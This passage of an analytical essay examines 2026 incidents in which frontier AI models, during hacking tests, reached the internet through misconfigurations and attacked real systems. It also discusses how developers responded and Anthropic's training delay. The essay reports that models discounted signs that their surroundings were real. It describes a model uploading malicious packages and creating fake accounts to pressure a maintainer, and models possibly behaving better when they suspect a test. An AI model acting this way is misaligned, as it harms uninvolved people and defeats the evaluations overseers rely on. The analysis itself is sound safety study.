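The incidents could also have come close together even if each company had noticed its own without prompting, because all four were building models that had recently become good at hacking and were testing that ability. The clearest sign of a prompted search would be an incident that sat unnoticed in a company's logs until after July 21. Disclosure dates don't show when companies discovered their incidents, because a company that already knew about one may find it easier to admit after a rival has gone first.

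Testers had told Anthropic's models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The company's report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), also blamed the models, which had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

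A Meta model under development got onto the internet and hacked a third party's system because an independent testing company had misconfigured the test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). Google's incident had more victims. The Wall Street Journal reported it in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

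Hacking tests have a weakness that helps explain why this happened at several companies. When testers switch off a model's safeguards, as OpenAI did, they deliberately remove several of the layers of defense that Reason compares to slices of cheese. Isolation from the internet is then nearly the only defense left, and one wrong setting is enough to cause an incident. An ordinary audit can easily miss this if it examines something else. METR's March exercise at Anthropic, for example, tested monitoring and security for the company's internal agents, not whether a hacking test is really offline.

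The companies' explanations lead to different repairs. If a supplier made a mistake, the supplier can correct the setting and testing can resume. Perrow thought managers prefer this kind of explanation. Anthropic's explanation is less comfortable because a correct setting would have kept its models away from real systems but would not have made them less reckless.

A separate incident supports Anthropic's view. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute later replayed the scenario, telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, so better labels on the test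 would not have solved the problem.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, which may be a real improvement. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the difference may come from models behaving better when they suspect a test.

OpenAI appears to have published more about what it changed than Meta or Google. To count as a reorganization, the changes at any of these companies would have to go beyond fixing the faulty setting. For example, a developer could require its own staff to confirm that a supplier's test is offline before it starts, or name the person who must approve switching safeguards off. Without such a rule, the next supplier could make the same mistake.

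OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* presents the intrusion and other misbehavior by models as reasons for stronger safety and security standards across the industry. That conclusion is reasonable, given that four developers had incidents. It also suits OpenAI, which ignored three warnings, because an industry-wide problem reflects less badly on the company. Railroads learned from one another's accidents largely through outside investigators and regulators. AI developers have no equivalent yet, so each depends on what its rivals choose to publish.

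### A delay without an incident

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller research projects would continue. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

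If Amodei is right, this was one of the more expensive safety decisions of the year, and no crisis prompted it. The audit idea doesn't account well for such cases. A researcher who credited that summer's break-ins with every change AI developers made after July would wrongly include this one, much as one might credit the B&O museum's roof collapse with plans its director already had.

Amodei's statement doesn't rule out that the incidents had some influence. He was writing four months after Anthropic's first disclosure, when Altman and other industry leaders were calling for a slowdown. An incident can make a decision easier to defend to staff and investors without being the reason for it. Nobody knows what Anthropic would have done if the summer had passed without incidents.

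The training delay is only a suspension, but another part of the announcement comes closer to reorganization. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The company calls this an experiment, so it may not last. In the coming months, outsiders can look at whether training resumes in January because security has improved or only because the planned date has arrived, and whether Anthropic still waits the full 14 days when a rival is ahead.
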